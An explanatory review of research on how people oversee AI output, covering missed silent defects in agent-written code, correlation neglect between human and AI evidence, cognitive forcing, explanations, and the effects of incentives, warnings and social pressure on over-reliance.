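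Oversight can be perceived, behavioural or effective. Perceived oversight is how confident people feel and how thoroughly they think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they do to check the work. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round of tasks was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not.

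Most of them had done some checking:

| How far the checking got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Any check beyond the compulsory automatic one | 65 |
| A check of something the task required | 40 |
| A result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| The person recognised the defect | 30 |
| The person then fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. In 23 tasks, they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code.

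One task shows why such checks were not enough. The function had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example could miss this, and so could a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero but the agent's version would return the full charge. Passing a test is no reason to become more confident if the code would pass with or without the defect. But one participant, describing the supplied tests and the automatic check, recalled that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

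Time spent and self-rated thoroughness were more informative than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, out of 5, on the task where they succeeded. A supervisor might learn more by asking how thoroughly someone checked than how sure they are. The thoroughness ratings are useful mainly for comparing a person's work with their own usual standard, because people who generally rated themselves higher did not check more than others.

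After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, while their average confidence hardly changed (4.17 before, 4.09 after). They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better at exposing defects. The improvement may have come from the feedback or simply from practice.

The study had no group that worked without the agent, so it cannot show that the agent raised anyone's confidence. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing 8% of the hardest and 75% of the easiest. The study gives stronger evidence that participants' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they succeeded.

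### The same evidence counts twice

Agreement between a person and an AI can also create false confidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both do, and their errors are independent, it is 83.1%. But if the AI uses the same evidence as the doctor and always flags the same patients, the probability is still 6.5% when they agree.

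Treating shared evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, modelled how it affects yes-or-no decisions. Let $\ell_H$ be the strength of the person's evidence and $\ell_A$ the strength of the AI's, both as log-odds, so that a positive number favours "yes". Someone who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

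$$\ell_H + \beta\,\ell_A,$$

where $\beta$ is their trust in the AI. At $\beta = 1$, they give its evidence full weight. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A weak AI can then make the person less accurate than they would be alone if

$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{\beta}{2}.$$

If the person fully trusts the AI, this can happen once they already have more than half of the AI's evidence. A slightly better AI can make matters worse by giving the person more evidence to count twice, but a much better AI helps because its new information outweighs the double counting.

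In the model, double counting seems to harm confidence more than accuracy. Suppose a person is 75% sure of an answer, which is odds of 3 to 1, and the AI repeats all of their evidence. If they count that evidence twice, the odds become 9 to 1 and they become 90% sure. They still make the same decision, so their accuracy doesn't change.

Accuracy falls when the AI repeats only part of the evidence, because that part then gets too much weight. If a person who is right 76% of the time gets advice from an AI that has a third of the same evidence and nothing else, their accuracy falls to about 75% under the formulas. When the person fully trusts the AI, the loss never exceeds about 1.5 percentage points. In the paper's model of someone who ignores the overlap, the combination can do worse than the person or worse than the AI, but never worse than both. *A new model helps AI and humans team up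 effectively*, WebWire's copy of MIT's press release about the work, instead describes people and AI with a lot of shared evidence as doing worse together than either would alone.

Kong and colleagues applied the model to the part of *ChatBench* in which people answered exam questions alone before seeing a response from GPT-4o or Llama. The data did not show harm from double counting. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, and people already had only an estimated 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's. They also gave the AI little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, double counting could lower accuracy only if this overlap in evidence exceeded about 86%. The researchers also rejected the assumption that people ignore overlap completely, but could not measure precisely how much people allow for it.

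The evidence for double counting is stronger in radiology, where a doctor and an AI may look at the same X-ray. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists failed to allow for the overlap between their information and the AI's. The radiologists also undervalued the AI's assessments, which partly offset the double counting.

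Evaluators could make the same mistake when one model writes an answer and a similar model approves it. If both models have learned the same false claim, their agreement is weak evidence, but the evaluator may treat it as two independent opinions. The MIT researchers did not test this case. They recommend training assistants to supply information that people lack, which would reduce the overlap.

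### Making people think before they see the advice

Evaluators who form an opinion before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested having people decide first, along with two other ways of slowing them down. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and explained its suggested replacements.

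Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to make a first choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
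| Followed the AI where it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people had lost on the AI's mistakes, but it did not make them clearly more accurate overall than people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Judging from the averages, the forcing group was right on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They apparently became somewhat more likely to reject good advice as well as bad.

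The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that making a first choice works better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to choosing a design.

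In later studies, people who had answered first still often changed their minds. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people guessed the answer to a question and then saw two AIs' answers. Even when they were highly confident, they kept their guess only 38.1% of the time. Most of the changes were improvements, because people alone were right on only slightly more than a third of the questions. After seeing the AIs' answers, they were right on 81.7%, compared with about three-quarters if they had always chosen the right answer when either AI gave it. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared doctors who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestions with doctors who used the AI throughout. Both groups became substantially more accurate, but some doctors who had diagnosed first replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

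A stricter approach collects the person's and the AI's judgments separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgments from people and AI is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. For example, an organisation could accept every verdict on which the person and the AI agree, and send the rest to a second person. If people are right 70% of the time, the AI 80%, and their errors are independent, this gives 82.6% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, but 38% of cases need a second person. The gain would also be smaller in practice, because people and AIs often make the same mistakes.

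### Explanations that make advice more acceptable

Explanations may make an AI's advice more convincing without helping people tell whether it is right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this advantage. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

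When the AI is very accurate, the same effect can look like better judgment, because accepting more of its answers is enough to raise accuracy. Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies found that explanations helped only when the AI alone was more accurate than both people alone and people working with the AI.

Quotations without a verdict, which helped people in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, are more promising.

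### Payment, warnings and social pressure

Paying people for accuracy reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it, both in fact-checking and in the film experiments. It is also hard to do in real oversight, because the employer has to know which judgments were correct. One option is to mix in some items with known answers and pay people for their accuracy on those.

Warnings have a mixed record. Jain and colleagues' warning did not prevent over-reliance. Experiencing a failure may work better, but perhaps not for long. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. The second figure comes from six people. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as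 after one (40%).

A warning can also make people ignore good advice. In the *ChatBench* data, when people's first answer differed from GPT-4o's, they switched to its answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the person's confidence and GPT-4o's record on that question. It chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of these cases and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. A general warning would have discouraged people from switching when they should have switched more often. With Llama, the same kind of rule would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because people could see flaws in Llama's reasoning that the rule did not account for.

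Social pressure can do similar harm. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers received recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time. No worker was more accurate than the AI when working alone, and every worker improved with its help. But they improved less when others could see how much they relied on it. About one in four of the workers who would otherwise have beaten the AI's 85% no longer did. A company that monitors how often its evaluators agree with the AI, hoping to discourage careless approval, could therefore make them less accurate.

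Some people trust an AI too much and others too little, so the right remedy may depend on the person. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, reports a test with more than 1,000 people in which recommendations that adapted to each user improved accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses, rotating staff and training people to notice fatigue, but they did not test these measures.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest a remedy aimed more directly at useless checks, but they have not tested it either. The software would tell people what a passed check establishes and which requirements nobody has tested. For the function that added up a customer's charges, it could have listed refunds as untested, so the participant would have known what to try next.
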